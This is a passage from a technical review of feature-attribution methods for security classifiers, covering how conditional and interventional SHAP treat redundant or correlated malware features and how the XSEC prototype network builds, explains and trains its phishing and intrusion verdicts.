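Mohseni and colleagues prove four lemmas about SHAP for static features of Windows programs, meaning features that a tool can measure without running the file. Examples are byte counts, byte entropy (how random the bytes look), text strings, headers and imported functions. These features depend on one another because they describe the same file. For example, packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code, changes the byte counts, entropy and strings at once.

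Interventional SHAP can combine some groups of features from one file with the rest from an unrelated file, such as the entropy of a packed program with the strings of an unpacked one. Mohseni and colleagues prove that if the groups are statistically dependent, these mixtures do not follow the distribution of real files. They also conclude that no real executable would look like these mixtures, which goes further than the proof. The proof applies even when the groups are only slightly correlated, and in that case every mixture may be a possible file that is just more or less common among the mixtures than among real files.

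El-Mahmoud and colleagues offer only weak evidence that the mixtures barely distort explanations. Averaged over four intrusion datasets, SHAP on a neural network had almost the same fidelity score in its standard configuration (0.63) as in their protocol-aware one (0.62). However, the test behind the score replaces features with their means, which can itself produce invalid flows.

Mohseni and colleagues also measured feature dependence in three collections of Windows programs. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the strongest correlations are among byte counts, strings and entropy. For EMBER-2024 they report interaction information, which is how much more information two feature groups provide about the prediction together than separately. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, occur among groups such as headers and imports. Mohseni and colleagues present these values as support for the lemma, but the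 values do not establish its condition, because two groups can provide more information together without depending on each other. For example, knowing whether two independent coin tosses match requires seeing both.

**Dilution by 1/m.** Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, and m − 1 other features carry exactly the same information. Conditional SHAP then gives each of the m features

φ = ( f(x) − average output ) / m

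When a model uses one of m features and any of them reveals that feature's value, conditional Shapley values credit the whole change in output to whichever becomes known first. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit. A feature with an attribution of 0.8 on its own falls to 0.4 with one redundant copy and to 0.27 with two, though the model has not changed. If the classifier also used an unrelated feature with an attribution of 0.3, adding two copies would move that feature to the top of the analyst's list. Interventional SHAP would leave the original at 0.8 and give the copies 0.

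Janzing and colleagues had already shown the case of one copy in 2019. Kumar and colleagues then worked out formulas for a redundant pair alongside a third feature, where the shares are not always 1/m. For the form-or-icon classifier, these formulas give one third of the credit each to the form, its copy and the icon. The form and the icon had one half each before the form was duplicated, so adding the copy reduces the icon's credit by a third.

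**Credit to unused features.** The same thing happens in a weaker form when a feature is only correlated with the one in use. Suppose a classifier uses entropy alone, and the vector also contains the number of imported functions, R. Conditional SHAP gives R

φ_R = ½ · ( average output for files with this value of R − average output for all files )

Suppose the classifier's output averages 0.3 over all files and 0.7 over files with as few imports as this one, and is 0.9 for this file. Of the 0.6 difference between this file's output and the overall average, R gets 0.2 and entropy gets the remaining 0.4. The classifier does not use the number of imports, but an analyst could easily conclude from R's share that it does. This result is consistent with the property that a feature without influence gets 0, because that property concerns influence on v. Learning the number of imports changes the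 expected output, even though changing the number would not change the classifier's output.

R's Shapley value can change sign in another collection of files. If few imports are typical of small harmless tools there, files with few imports might average 0.3 while all files average 0.5, and R would get −0.1. The explanation would then count few imports as a sign of harmlessness, even though the classifier and the file are the same.

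Interventional SHAP always gives this unused feature a score of 0, but the sign of its score for a feature that the classifier does use can depend on the reference sample. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the interventional score for a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its mean in the reference sample. With a weight of 0.01 per character, the length of the 118-character URL scores +0.48 if the sample's mean length is 70 and −0.12 if it is 130. Both versions therefore need a stated reference sample.

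### The redundancy experiment on EMBER-2018

Mohseni and colleagues tested the dilution lemma on two malware detectors built with LightGBM and XGBoost, libraries that combine many decision trees. Both detectors reach an AUC of 0.990 on EMBER-2018, meaning they rank a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99% of the time. The researchers added exact copies of features and compared the importance of the originals before and after.

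With LightGBM, the summed attribution of 20 features fell from 4.08 to 2.061 when each had one copy, and the copies received 2.262. The 49.5% loss is very close to the 50% that the lemma predicts. In a longer series with up to 100 copies per feature group, the mean loss was 44.6% and the median 44.3%. XGBoost's results were erratic, with a mean loss of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. Some groups lost more than 80%, while others occasionally gained. Predictive performance did not change, so Mohseni and colleagues attribute the shift to the explanation alone.

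That inference holds only if the detectors stayed the same. Mohseni and colleagues call them fixed, but attribute LightGBM's levelling off to further copies that "enter few or no splits", and XGBoost's swings to how it breaks ties among duplicates when it selects splits. Trees acquire their splits during training, so if the trees split on copies, they must have been trained after the copies were added. "Fixed" may mean only that the settings stayed the same.

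The results also suggest that the models were retrained after the copies were added. Trees trained without the copies could not split on them, so both versions of TreeSHAP, the usual choice for such detectors, would give every copy exactly 0. Kumar and colleagues make this point about the original version, noting that the trees contain no information about variables outside the model. An exact conditional calculation would credit unused copies, but it would give them the same total as the originals, whereas the copies received about 10% more. It would also reduce an original feature's share with every further copy. A hundred copies should take 99% of the credit, yet with LightGBM the share lost by the originals settled between 40% and 50%.

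Mohseni and colleagues do not name the SHAP version behind these figures or describe a second round of training, so it is still an inference that they retrained the detectors. They cite a code repository for the experiments, and checking whether that code trains the detectors again after adding the copies would settle the question.

If it does, part of the credit given to the copies is justified. The new detector is as accurate as the old one, but it would be computing its output from both columns, so changing only the copy would change that output. The fall from 4.08 to 2.061 would then reflect a real change in the detector, and the experiment would not test the lemma, which concerns features that the classifier ignores. This would also explain XGBoost's erratic results, because identical columns offer identical splits and XGBoost's arbitrary choice between them determines which one gets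 the credit. The original TreeSHAP may add to the variation. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make the same predictions but get different TreeSHAP scores.

The proof of the lemma is sound, so the lemma holds regardless of the experiment. A clean test would keep the trained trees, add duplicate features that the trees do not use, and compute both interventional and conditional SHAP values. The interventional values should stay the same, and the conditional values for the original features should fall by about half.

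Either way, a redundant column can halve a feature's score in a list of important features without affecting accuracy. One remedy is to treat redundant features as a single player, which then receives the full 0.8, but someone has to decide which features belong together. Frye and colleagues propose giving the credit to the feature that causes the others, but Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on how much the user already knows about the causes. A prototype network doesn't automatically avoid the problem either. Shreekumar and colleagues penalise XSEC's masks for selecting the same features, but a mask with only the original and a mask with only its copy count as completely different.

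### The case for SHAP

Chen and colleagues argue that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP is wrong in general and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), interventional SHAP estimates how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, while conditional SHAP estimates how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature's value. On this view, crediting a feature the model doesn't use is a mistake only if the user wanted to know what the model uses.

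Chen and colleagues support their argument with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict which LendingClub borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their means. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is close to true by definition, because in a linear model the interventional score βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly the change produced by setting a feature to its mean.

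The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Chen and colleagues fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it also credited genes the model had ignored. Its ranking is more useful to a researcher choosing which genes to test next, even though it describes the model less accurately.

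A developer who suspects that a malware classifier relies on a dataset artefact needs the interventional version, because it shows which features the classifier uses. The conditional version can help detect indirect dependence on a feature that isn't an input. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts death within five years, and conditional SHAP still assigned it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. A developer could check in the same way whether a classifier that never sees a file's collection date still depends on it through other features.

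Not everyone accepts this division of labour. Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so an input's influence is how the output responds when that input is changed and the others vary as usual. They therefore reject conditional SHAP for explaining models. Kumar and colleagues find serious faults in both versions and advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Mohseni and colleagues are less critical than their title suggests and accept SHAP as a limited diagnostic, provided the user states the data distribution and checks the result against domain knowledge.

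Users of conditional SHAP have to estimate it, because the exact values require the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) approximates these distributions with models pretrained on tables. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that conditional scores are highly sensitive to sparse data.

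The dilution lemma describes an extreme case of this problem. Suppose we average the classifier's output over the files in the sample that share the known values, and no other file shares any value with x. Any single feature then identifies x and determines the output, so the features are redundant and all get the same score, whatever the classifier computes. Measurements with many decimal places, such as entropy, come close to this case, so any usable estimate must also use files with similar values.

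When there is enough compute for both versions, comparing them is more informative than choosing one. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines them to separate the effect of the model from the effect of dependence between features. For classifier B above, the protocol's score of 0.05 would split into 0 from the model and 0.05 from the fact that only TCP flows have resets.

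## How a prototype network classifies and explains a feature vector in one pass

XSEC, by Shreekumar and colleagues, explains its classification of a page using the similarity scores that produced it and the masks that the network learned during training. Unlike LIME and SHAP, it does not need to run the network again.

### From features to a verdict

A trained XSEC network holds k prototypes for each of its C classes, and each prototype pⱼ has its own mask mⱼ. For the phishing data, C is 2 and k is 10, which makes 20 prototypes and 20 masks. Each mask has 38 entries, one per feature. Each prototype has 128 entries, because the network's encoder turns its input into 128 numbers. The network classifies a page x in four steps:

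1. Select. Multiply x by each mask, entry by entry: qⱼ = x ⊙ mⱼ. A feature keeps its value where the mask is 1 and becomes 0 where the mask is 0.
2. Encode. The encoder f turns each qⱼ into an embedding f(qⱼ).
3. Compare. Measure the squared distance between each embedding and its prototype, dⱼ = ‖f(qⱼ) − pⱼ‖², and convert it into a similarity, sⱼ = log((dⱼ + 1)/(dⱼ + ε)).
4. Score the classes. Add up the similarities with one set of weights per class, zₗ = Σⱼ Wⱼₗ · sⱼ, and convert the class scores z into probabilities with softmax, which divides exp(zₗ) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes.

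All masks share one encoder, which is an ordinary neural network in four of the five tasks and a recurrent one for NSL-KDD. The encoder receives the selected features together, so it can respond to combinations of them. Shreekumar and colleagues give the example of links and images, which may indicate phishing when they occur together even if neither does alone. One pass runs the encoder on 20 masked copies of the page, or 50 for the five malware families, but the prediction requires all of these runs anyway.

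The similarity formula comes from ProtoPNet, the image network by Chen and colleagues. Similarity falls fastest with distance when the embedding is close to the prototype. Ignoring ε, a distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.62, a distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a distance of 10 gives 0.10. The constant ε lies between 0 and 1 and prevents division by zero when the embedding and the prototype coincide. Because ε is below 1, every similarity is positive.

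The masks are the same for every page. A separate network generates them, always from a vector of zeros, so its output never changes once training ends. A developer can store the 20 masks, discard the network that made them, and see in advance which features each prototype can use. The first step alone guarantees that a feature with a 0 in all 20 masks cannot influence any verdict.

Masking before encoding guarantees this. *ProtoMask* (2025) applies a similar idea to images by dividing the picture into segments and limiting each prototype's view to one of them. The method was motivated by earlier research showing that the heat maps accompanying image prototypes did not match how the network behaved.

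### From similarities to importance scores

Once XSEC has predicted a class, it takes the n prototypes of that class with the highest similarities. It then adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity:

w = Σ sⱼ · mⱼ, summed over these n prototypes

A feature's importance is therefore the total similarity of the selected prototypes whose masks include it. Shreekumar and colleagues settled on n = 3.

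In this invented example, a small network has two prototypes per class and uses four standardised features: number of links, URL length, number of form fields and domain age. The page to classify, x = (1.0, 1.5, 0.8, −1.2), has more links, a longer URL, more form fields and a younger domain than average.

| Prototype | Mask | Input to the encoder | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
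| Phishing 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1.0, 1.5, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Phishing 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0.8, 0) | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Harmless 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −1.2) | 4 | 0.22 |
| Harmless 2 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1.0, 0, 0, −1.2) | 2 | 0.41 |

During the first phase of training, XSEC fixes the last layer's weights at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. With these weights, the class scores are

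- phishing: 2.40 + 1.10 − 0.5 · (0.22 + 0.41) = 3.18
- harmless: 0.22 + 0.41 − 0.5 · (2.40 + 1.10) = −1.12

Softmax turns the gap of 4.30 into a phishing probability of about 99%. With n = 2, the explanation is

w = 2.40 · (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1.10 · (0, 1, 1, 0) = (2.40, 3.50, 1.10, 0)

URL length comes first because both phishing masks include it. Links come second, form fields third, and domain age gets nothing.

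### The weights of the last layer

The formula for w includes the similarities and the masks but not the weights W, although the class scores depend on all three. Omitting W doesn't change the ranking as long as every phishing prototype has the same weight for phishing. But a second phase of training adjusts the last layer and can make these weights unequal.

Suppose it sets the phishing weight of the first prototype to 0.5 and that of the second to 2. The first prototype now contributes 0.5 · 2.40 = 1.20 to the phishing score, and the second contributes 2 · 1.10 = 2.20. XSEC's explanation stays the same because the page, the masks and the similarities have not changed.

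| Feature | XSEC's importance | Contribution with weights 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| URL length | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| Links | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Form fields | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Domain age | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who checks the top two features would look at URL length and links, although the prototype that uses form fields contributed more to the verdict than the one that uses links.

ProtoPNet's explanations include the weights. For a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show a similarity of 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing, then multiply each similarity by its weight and add the results to the total for the species. They compare this to a scoring sheet. XSEC uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula and starting weights, and also trains the last layer separately from the rest of the network, but its explanation leaves out the multiplication by weights.

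The gap may be small in practice. According to *Beyond L₂* (2026), which studies networks of this family, a prototype's weight for its own class is traditionally around 1. If XSEC's own-class weights also stay close to 1 after the second phase, the similarities are nearly the same as the contributions. However, the second phase penalises only the weights between a prototype and other classes, so the penalty does not keep own-class weights equal or even positive. If one were negative, XSEC would list features as reasons for a verdict when they had counted against it.

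A prototype's learned weights do not always favour the class it resembles. The digit network of Li and colleagues passes distances to the last layer, so a strongly negative weight means that closeness to the prototype favours a class. In the published weights, the most negative weight was for the digit that the prototype resembled in 14 of the 15 cases. Shreekumar and colleagues do not report the weights of XSEC's last layer. There are only 40 for the phishing task, so someone who has trained the network can print them and multiply each similarity by its weight with very little computation.

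They should also check for a bias, a constant that a layer adds to a class score whatever the input. ProtoPNet has none in its last layer, so each class score is exactly the sum of the weighted similarities. Shreekumar and colleagues do not say whether XSEC's last layer has one. If it does, part of each class score does not come from the prototypes.

### Prototypes that the explanation leaves out

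Domain age got an importance of 0 for the example page, but it affects the verdict through both harmless prototypes. The phishing probability depends on the difference between the two class scores:

z(phishing) − z(harmless) = Σⱼ (Wⱼ,phishing − Wⱼ,harmless) · sⱼ

With the starting weights, each phishing prototype adds 1.5 times its similarity to this difference, and each harmless prototype subtracts 1.5 times its similarity.

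Now suppose the page is on an old domain instead of a young one and nothing else changes. Neither phishing mask includes domain age, so both phishing similarities stay the same. The distances to the two harmless prototypes fall to, say, 0.1 and 1.

| | Young domain | Old domain |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to harmless 1 | 0.22 | 2.40 |
| Similarity to harmless 2 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Phishing probability | 99% | 65% |
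| XSEC's importance for domain age | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on the score difference of the prototypes that use domain age | −0.94 | −4.64 |

Both pages get the same importance scores, (2.40, 3.50, 1.10, 0). The analyst can see from the probability that the second case is less certain, but she can't see that the domain's age is the reason. She would want to know that before blocking a supplier's log-in page.

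If the distance to the second harmless prototype fell a little further, to 0.4, its similarity would rise to 1.25 and the verdict would change to harmless. XSEC would then explain the verdict with the harmless masks, and the feature scores would become (1.25, 0, 0, 3.65). Domain age would jump from last place to first when the page crossed the decision boundary, even though its influence on the classification score had already been growing.

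The second phase of training shrinks the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to towards 0, so that a verdict depends mainly on matches with the predicted class. Shreekumar and colleagues call this relying on positive evidence. But even if all these weights reached 0, the harmless prototypes would still raise the harmless score. The page on the old domain would score 3.50 for phishing and 3.09 for harmless, which gives a 60% probability of phishing.

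*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) describes a network for animal images that goes further, replacing every negative weight with 0 and using no bias. Each class score is then an exact sum of the evidence for that class, which makes a single score easy to read. An explanation of the verdict would still have to include the other class's sum.

A related problem with ProtoPNet's own explanations is that showing only the best-matching prototype can give the same explanation for different verdicts. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a hypothetical network that distinguishes emperor from royal penguins using five prototypes. One picture matches the royal beak with a similarity of 8 and the emperor's yellow neck patch with only 3, and the class scores are 115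 for royal and 47 for emperor. In a second picture, the royal beak still scores 8, but two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7, and the class scores are 115 for royal and 137 for emperor. The royal beak is the best match in both pictures, so it would be the whole explanation for both.

This exact mistake cannot occur with XSEC, because it selects only prototypes of the predicted class, but this restriction also removes some information. If XSEC ranked all four prototypes of the first example page together, the two phishing prototypes would come first, and the reader could conclude that neither harmless prototype scored above 1.10. The harmless total would then be at most 2.20, less than the 3.50 for phishing, so with the starting weights the reader could confirm the verdict from the list alone. A list of only the best phishing prototypes doesn't show the reader how high the harmless ones could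 have scored.

Soria and colleagues calculated how many prototypes such a joint list needs before it guarantees the verdict. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image task, the average was 41.4 with 10 prototypes per class at the start of training. It was 36.9 for correctly classified images and 61.9 for misclassified ones. Handwritten digits were the only task where fewer than 10 were enough on average. These image networks have more prototypes than XSEC, and a two-class task should need fewer, but a list of three probably won't be enough very often.

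Weak matches within the predicted class can also add up. Suppose the three best of ten phishing prototypes have similarities of 2.40, 1.10 and 0.69, and the other seven have 0.41 each. Those seven contribute 2.87, about 40% of the evidence for phishing, but none of it appears in the explanation. Shreekumar and colleagues found that using more than three prototypes did not improve their fidelity scores much and sometimes lowered them, which they attribute to noise. But the larger explanations still left out the prototypes' weights and the other class, so this result does not test whether an explanation that included both would do better.

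A more complete explanation could use every prototype and multiply each mask by its effect on the difference between the classes. With the starting weights, links would get 2.99 on the page with the young domain, URL length 5.25, form fields 1.65 and domain age −0.94. On the old domain, domain age would get −4.64. This calculation uses only numbers XSEC has already computed, but it lists more features and still treats all features in a mask alike.

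### What happens inside a mask

The first phishing prototype credits links and URL length with 2.40 each because its mask includes both, but the encoder may hardly use one of them.

Suppose that, for this mask, the encoder returns just two numbers, which are the URL length unchanged and one tenth of the number of links. The page's embedding is then (1.5, 0.1). If the prototype is at (1.8, 0), the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, as in the example. Setting each feature to 0 in turn shows what it did:

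| Change | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| URL length set to 0 | 3.25 | 0.27 |
| Links set to 0 | 0.09 | 2.49 |

The match depends almost entirely on URL length. The links weakened it slightly, but XSEC still gives them an importance score of 2.40. Similarities are positive and mask values are not negative, so importance scores cannot fall below 0 and cannot show that a feature weakened a match.

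Shreekumar and colleagues constrain the encoder so that a small change in its input causes only a limited change in the embedding. This limits a feature's influence but sets no minimum, so an encoder that ignored links completely would satisfy the constraint.

The opposite error is also possible because the masks are only approximately binary. A sigmoid function keeps their values between 0 and 1, and a training penalty pushes them towards either end. Shreekumar and colleagues describe no final step that rounds them. If a feature's mask value were 0.05, the encoder would receive a twentieth of the feature's value, but a weight of 20 in its first layer would restore the original. The feature could then fully influence the match but get an importance of only 0.05 · 2.40 = 0.12. A developer can rule this out by rounding the masks after training and checking that the accuracy stays the same.

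The masks also don't show which values of a feature matter. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) makes this objection to TabCBM, an earlier network for tables, and calls its masks "value-agnostic". The objection applies equally to XSEC. From an importance of 3.50 for URL length, an analyst can learn that the length counted towards phishing, but not whether the network associates phishing with long or short URLs. Shreekumar and colleagues print the item's own value next to each feature in their examples, which helps, but the analyst still doesn't know what range of values would match the prototype.

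The same two researchers had already built MEDIC, a network that avoids this problem, described in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026). MEDIC first divides each continuous measurement into ranges, whose boundaries it learns during training, and gives each range its own entry in the input. A mask can therefore select "high blood pressure" instead of "blood pressure". MEDIC rounds its masks to exactly 0 or 1 partway through training. At the end, it replaces each prototype with the embedding of the most similar part of a real patient record, so a doctor can look at that part of the record. However, the network cannot distinguish between values within a range. If one range covered all URLs over 100 characters, a URL of 101 characters would count the same as one of 300.

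XSEC's prototypes need not match any real page, but a developer could find the training pages whose masked embeddings are closest to a prototype and list their values for the selected features. If the 20 pages closest to the first phishing prototype all had URLs between 105 and 140 characters, the analyst would have a usable description of what that prototype represents. This requires no retraining, but the description is less reliable when even the closest pages are far from the prototype.

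### What a zero means

XSEC sets a masked feature to 0, its average in the standardised training data, just as LIME and occlusion do when they switch a feature off. But XSEC's encoder was trained on masked vectors. If a mask excludes the icon feature, the encoder always receives a 0 for it, so it doesn't matter that no real page could have this average value.

XSEC's explanations still depend on the network's internal workings, even though XSEC avoids altered pages. The valid-query theorem by El-Mahmoud and colleagues covers methods that learn about a model only from its outputs, whereas XSEC reads its masks directly. Two XSEC networks could give the same probabilities for every real page but different explanations, because their masks could differ. For example, if two features always change together, each network might select a different one.

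A selected feature can also be 0 because the page has the average value for that feature. If the URL in the example had exactly the average length, its standardised length would be 0, and the encoder would receive the same vector whether or not the mask included URL length. Occlusion would therefore give URL length an importance of 0, while XSEC would give it the full similarity of every selected prototype whose mask includes it.

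Neither answer is simply wrong. The prototype may represent URLs of average length, in which case a much longer URL would have weakened the match. But XSEC reports only which features the best comparisons used, so readers who treat its list as a measure of how much each feature changed the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

### A fixed stock of explanations

Fixed masks also limit how much explanations can vary between pages. With 10 prototypes per class and n = 3, each class has at most 10 · 9 · 8 / 6 = 120 sets of masks, one for each choice of three prototypes. A two-class task therefore has at most 240 sets, and the five malware families have at most 600.

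The similarities differ from page to page, so the scores can take any number of values within one set, but the ranking is much more constrained. If the masks are exactly binary, a feature's score depends only on which of the three masks include it. Seven combinations include at least one mask, and all features with the same combination get the same score. For a PDF file with 135 features, this can produce large groups of ties. If the masks are only nearly binary, small differences between mask values, such as 0.99 and 0.97, decide the order within a group, and this order has nothing to do with the file.

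Ranking the three prototypes by similarity also nearly fixes the order of the seven groups. Features in all three masks come first, followed by those in only the first and second masks, then those in only the first and third. Features in the first mask alone can rank above or below those in only the second and third, but the rest of the order is fixed. Ten prototypes can fill the three places in 720 ways, each allowing two orders of the groups, so each class has at most 1,440 rankings, however many pages the network examines.

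Shreekumar and colleagues publish explanations for four network flows, two that XSEC labelled benign and two that it labelled malicious. In each pair, one label was wrong, but both flows got nearly the same explanation. For the flows labelled benign, the leading features are the DNS query type, the TCP flags and the minimum time to live, a counter that limits how many routers a packet may pass. For those labelled malicious, they are the number of packets between 128 and 256 bytes, the number of incoming packets and again the minimum time to live.

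This lets a developer review all 20 masks of the intrusion detector before anyone uses it. It also means that the list an analyst sees may describe the usual pattern of the class more than anything unusual about the flow she is examining. A feature that appears in none of the ten malicious masks can never appear in the explanation of a malicious verdict, however extreme its value. Four flows are too few to tell how often explanations repeat, but anyone who runs XSEC's released code on the test set can count the distinct lists.

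## Training the prototype network and choosing its settings

XSEC first learns its masks, encoder and prototypes together, with the weights of its last layer fixed at 1 and −0.5. It then freezes those three parts and adjusts only the last layer. This schedule follows ProtoPNet's, but ProtoPNet also replaces each prototype with a real training example, a step that Shreekumar and colleagues do not describe. An analyst using XSEC therefore sees feature scores but no earlier case to compare with the alert.

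### Learning masks, encoder and prototypes together

The joint phase minimises a weighted sum of five losses. The last column gives the weights that Shreekumar and colleagues chose for the phishing data.

| Loss | Formula | What it encourages | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −(1/N) Σᵢ log c(yᵢ) | A high probability for the true class | 3.5 |
| Sparsity | (1/(C·k)) Σⱼ ‖mⱼ‖² | Few features in each mask | 5.0 |
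| Clustering | (1/N) Σᵢ min ‖f(qⱼ) − pⱼ‖², over the prototypes of item i's class | At least one close match per item | 0.5 |
| Near-binary masks | Σⱼ ‖mⱼ ⊙ (1 − mⱼ)‖² | Mask values near 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Mask dissimilarity | Σ mᵢ·mⱼ / (‖mᵢ‖‖mⱼ‖), over all pairs of masks | Different features in different masks | 0.5 |

N is the number of training items, and c(yᵢ) is the probability the network gives to the true class of item i. The item's cross-entropy is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 3.00 when it is 5%. For a mask of 0s and 1s, ‖mⱼ‖² is the number of selected features. A mask entry of 0.5 adds 0.0625 to the near-binary loss, while an entry of 0 or 1 adds nothing. The cosine between two masks is 1 if they select the same features and 0 if they have none in common.

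The fixed last layer ties each prototype to its class. Chen and colleagues explain that in ProtoPNet, an image too close to another class's prototype gets a lower score for its own class. This raises the cross-entropy, so the encoder has to move the two apart. If the last layer could change at the same time, training could instead turn a phishing prototype into evidence for harmless pages. ProtoPNet also has a separation loss, which directly rewards distance from the nearest prototype of any other class. XSEC has no such loss and relies on the last layer's −0.5 weights.

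The network that generates the masks seems larger than necessary. For the phishing data, it has about 1.4 million weights after its first layer and produces 760 numbers that are the same for every page. MEDIC, Karolczak and Stefanowski's network for medical tables, learns the mask entries directly. Shreekumar and colleagues do not compare the two methods, so a builder could first try learning the entries directly, which is simpler.

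### Adjusting the last layer

Once the masks, encoder and prototypes are final, XSEC trains the last layer to minimise

cross-entropy + λ · Σ |Wⱼₗ|, over all pairs in which prototype j does not belong to class l

The second term is the penalty that shrinks the −0.5 weights towards 0. Chen and colleagues point out that this problem is convex because only the last layer's weights change. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a builder can repeat this phase with little computation after any change to the prototypes.

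### How the masks can collapse

Shreekumar and colleagues retrained XSEC several times, leaving out a different loss each time. Leaving out the sparsity, near-binary or clustering loss lowered the fidelity scores on several datasets. Leaving out the dissimilarity loss had a much worse effect. Without it, the phishing network learned masks of only zeros, and Shreekumar and colleagues omitted the networks trained without this loss from one fidelity test because those networks predicted a single class.

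The published weights show why training can favor empty masks. The phishing data has equally many pages of each class, so a network that always outputs 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69. With a weight of 3.5, perfect classification would therefore reduce the weighted cross-entropy by at most 2.43. But 20 masks with one feature each have a weighted sparsity loss of 5.0. Without the dissimilarity loss, empty masks would give a lower total loss than any 20 masks that select ten or more features in total.

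The dissimilarity loss counters this by adding up the cosine similarities of all 190 pairs of masks. Twenty identical masks have a weighted loss of 95, so minimizing the loss strongly pushes the masks to differ. However, cosine similarity depends only on the masks' directions, not their sizes. The pair (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) has the same similarity as the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), so this loss does not stop masks from shrinking.

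The near-binary loss should prevent shrinking, but its published weight looks too low. For one mask entry with value v, the sparsity and near-binary losses together contribute

0.25·v² + 0.5·v²(1 − v)²

The formula gives 0.25 at v = 1, 0.09 at v = 0.5 and 0.002 at v = 0.05. Its value keeps falling as v goes from 1 to 0, so mainly the cross-entropy has to keep useful entries near 1. The formula has a low point near v = 1 only if the near-binary weight is more than 8/(C·k) times the sparsity weight. For phishing, that would require a near-binary weight above 2.0 instead of 0.5, and the weights for the other four datasets are also too low. Unless the released code scales the losses differently, a builder should expect some entries well below 1 and print the masks to check.

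Changing the number of prototypes also changes the balance between the dissimilarity and sparsity losses. With three prototypes per class instead of ten, the phishing network has only 15 pairs of masks, and the dissimilarity loss for identical masks drops from 95 to 7.5 while the sparsity loss stays the same. Shreekumar and colleagues blame the poor results of such small networks on a lack of capacity, but the weaker dissimilarity loss could also explain them. Averaging that loss over the pairs would keep the balance from depending on the number of prototypes.

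### How to notice a collapse

When all masks are empty, the encoder receives the same zeros for every page, so every page gets the same probability and every feature gets an importance of 0. Shreekumar and colleagues report perfect stability for every network in this experiment, including the collapsed ones, so the stability score does not reveal the problem.

A network that predicts a single class is easy to spot in a two-class task. Its recall and false positive rate are both 100% if it labels everything malicious, and both 0% if it labels everything harmless. With more classes, averages can hide the failure. One collapsed network for the five malware families assigned every program to the same family, so its false positive rate was 100% for that family and 0% for the other four. These average to 20%, which looks like a moderate problem. Counting the predictions per class reveals the collapse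 immediately.

Empty masks are harder to notice when there are only a few. Suppose one phishing mask and one harmless mask select nothing. Both prototypes can then lie at the embedding of the zero vector, making the clustering loss 0 for every page although the network has learned nothing about the pages. With ε = 0.0001, both similarities are always 9.2, and with the starting weights they cancel out in the verdict. The prototype of the predicted class still takes one of the three places in every explanation without contributing a feature. A separation loss like ProtoPNet's would discourage this, because every page would be at distance 0 from a prototype of the wrong class.

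A builder can find prototypes with constant similarity by checking whether each prototype's similarity varies across the validation set. An existing entropy measure could mislead the builder. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) sorts each prototype's similarities into ten bins and computes their entropy, counting low values as good. If a prototype's similarity is constant, all its values fall into one bin and its entropy is 0, the best possible score.

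### How many features, and how many masks per explanation

Shreekumar and colleagues recommend reducing the number of features before training. They tested this on the malware families:

| Features | Prototypes per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 94.79% |
| 200 | 20 | 95.62% |
| 500 | 50 | 96.36% |

The paper calls the improvement slight, but it means 30% fewer errors. Some of it comes from the extra prototypes, because a network with 100 features and 20 prototypes per class already reached 95.13%. Using more features also makes the explanations longer. The share of features that matter stayed about the same, so a list of 10 features out of 100 becomes 50 out of 500, too many for an analyst to read during an incident. The fidelity scores were also better with fewer features.

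Shreekumar and colleagues kept the features with the highest ANOVA F-values, which compare the differences between class averages with the spread within each class. This method scores each feature separately, so it can remove a feature that is useful only in combination with another before training starts. XSEC's masks are designed to find such combinations. A builder who uses this filter could add back features that experts know matter together, and should calculate the F-values from the training items only.

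The other setting that affects the length of an explanation is n, the number of masks XSEC adds up. One mask was too few on the PDF, phishing and malware-family data. On the two network datasets, n = 1 scored badly when the test used only the few highest-ranked features, but its scores improved quickly as the test used more. Three masks worked best on most datasets. Larger values of n lowered the scores mainly when the test used a long list of features, because the additional masks mostly affect the lower ranks. XSEC uses n only after predicting the class, so a builder can compare several values without retraining.

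### The order of tuning

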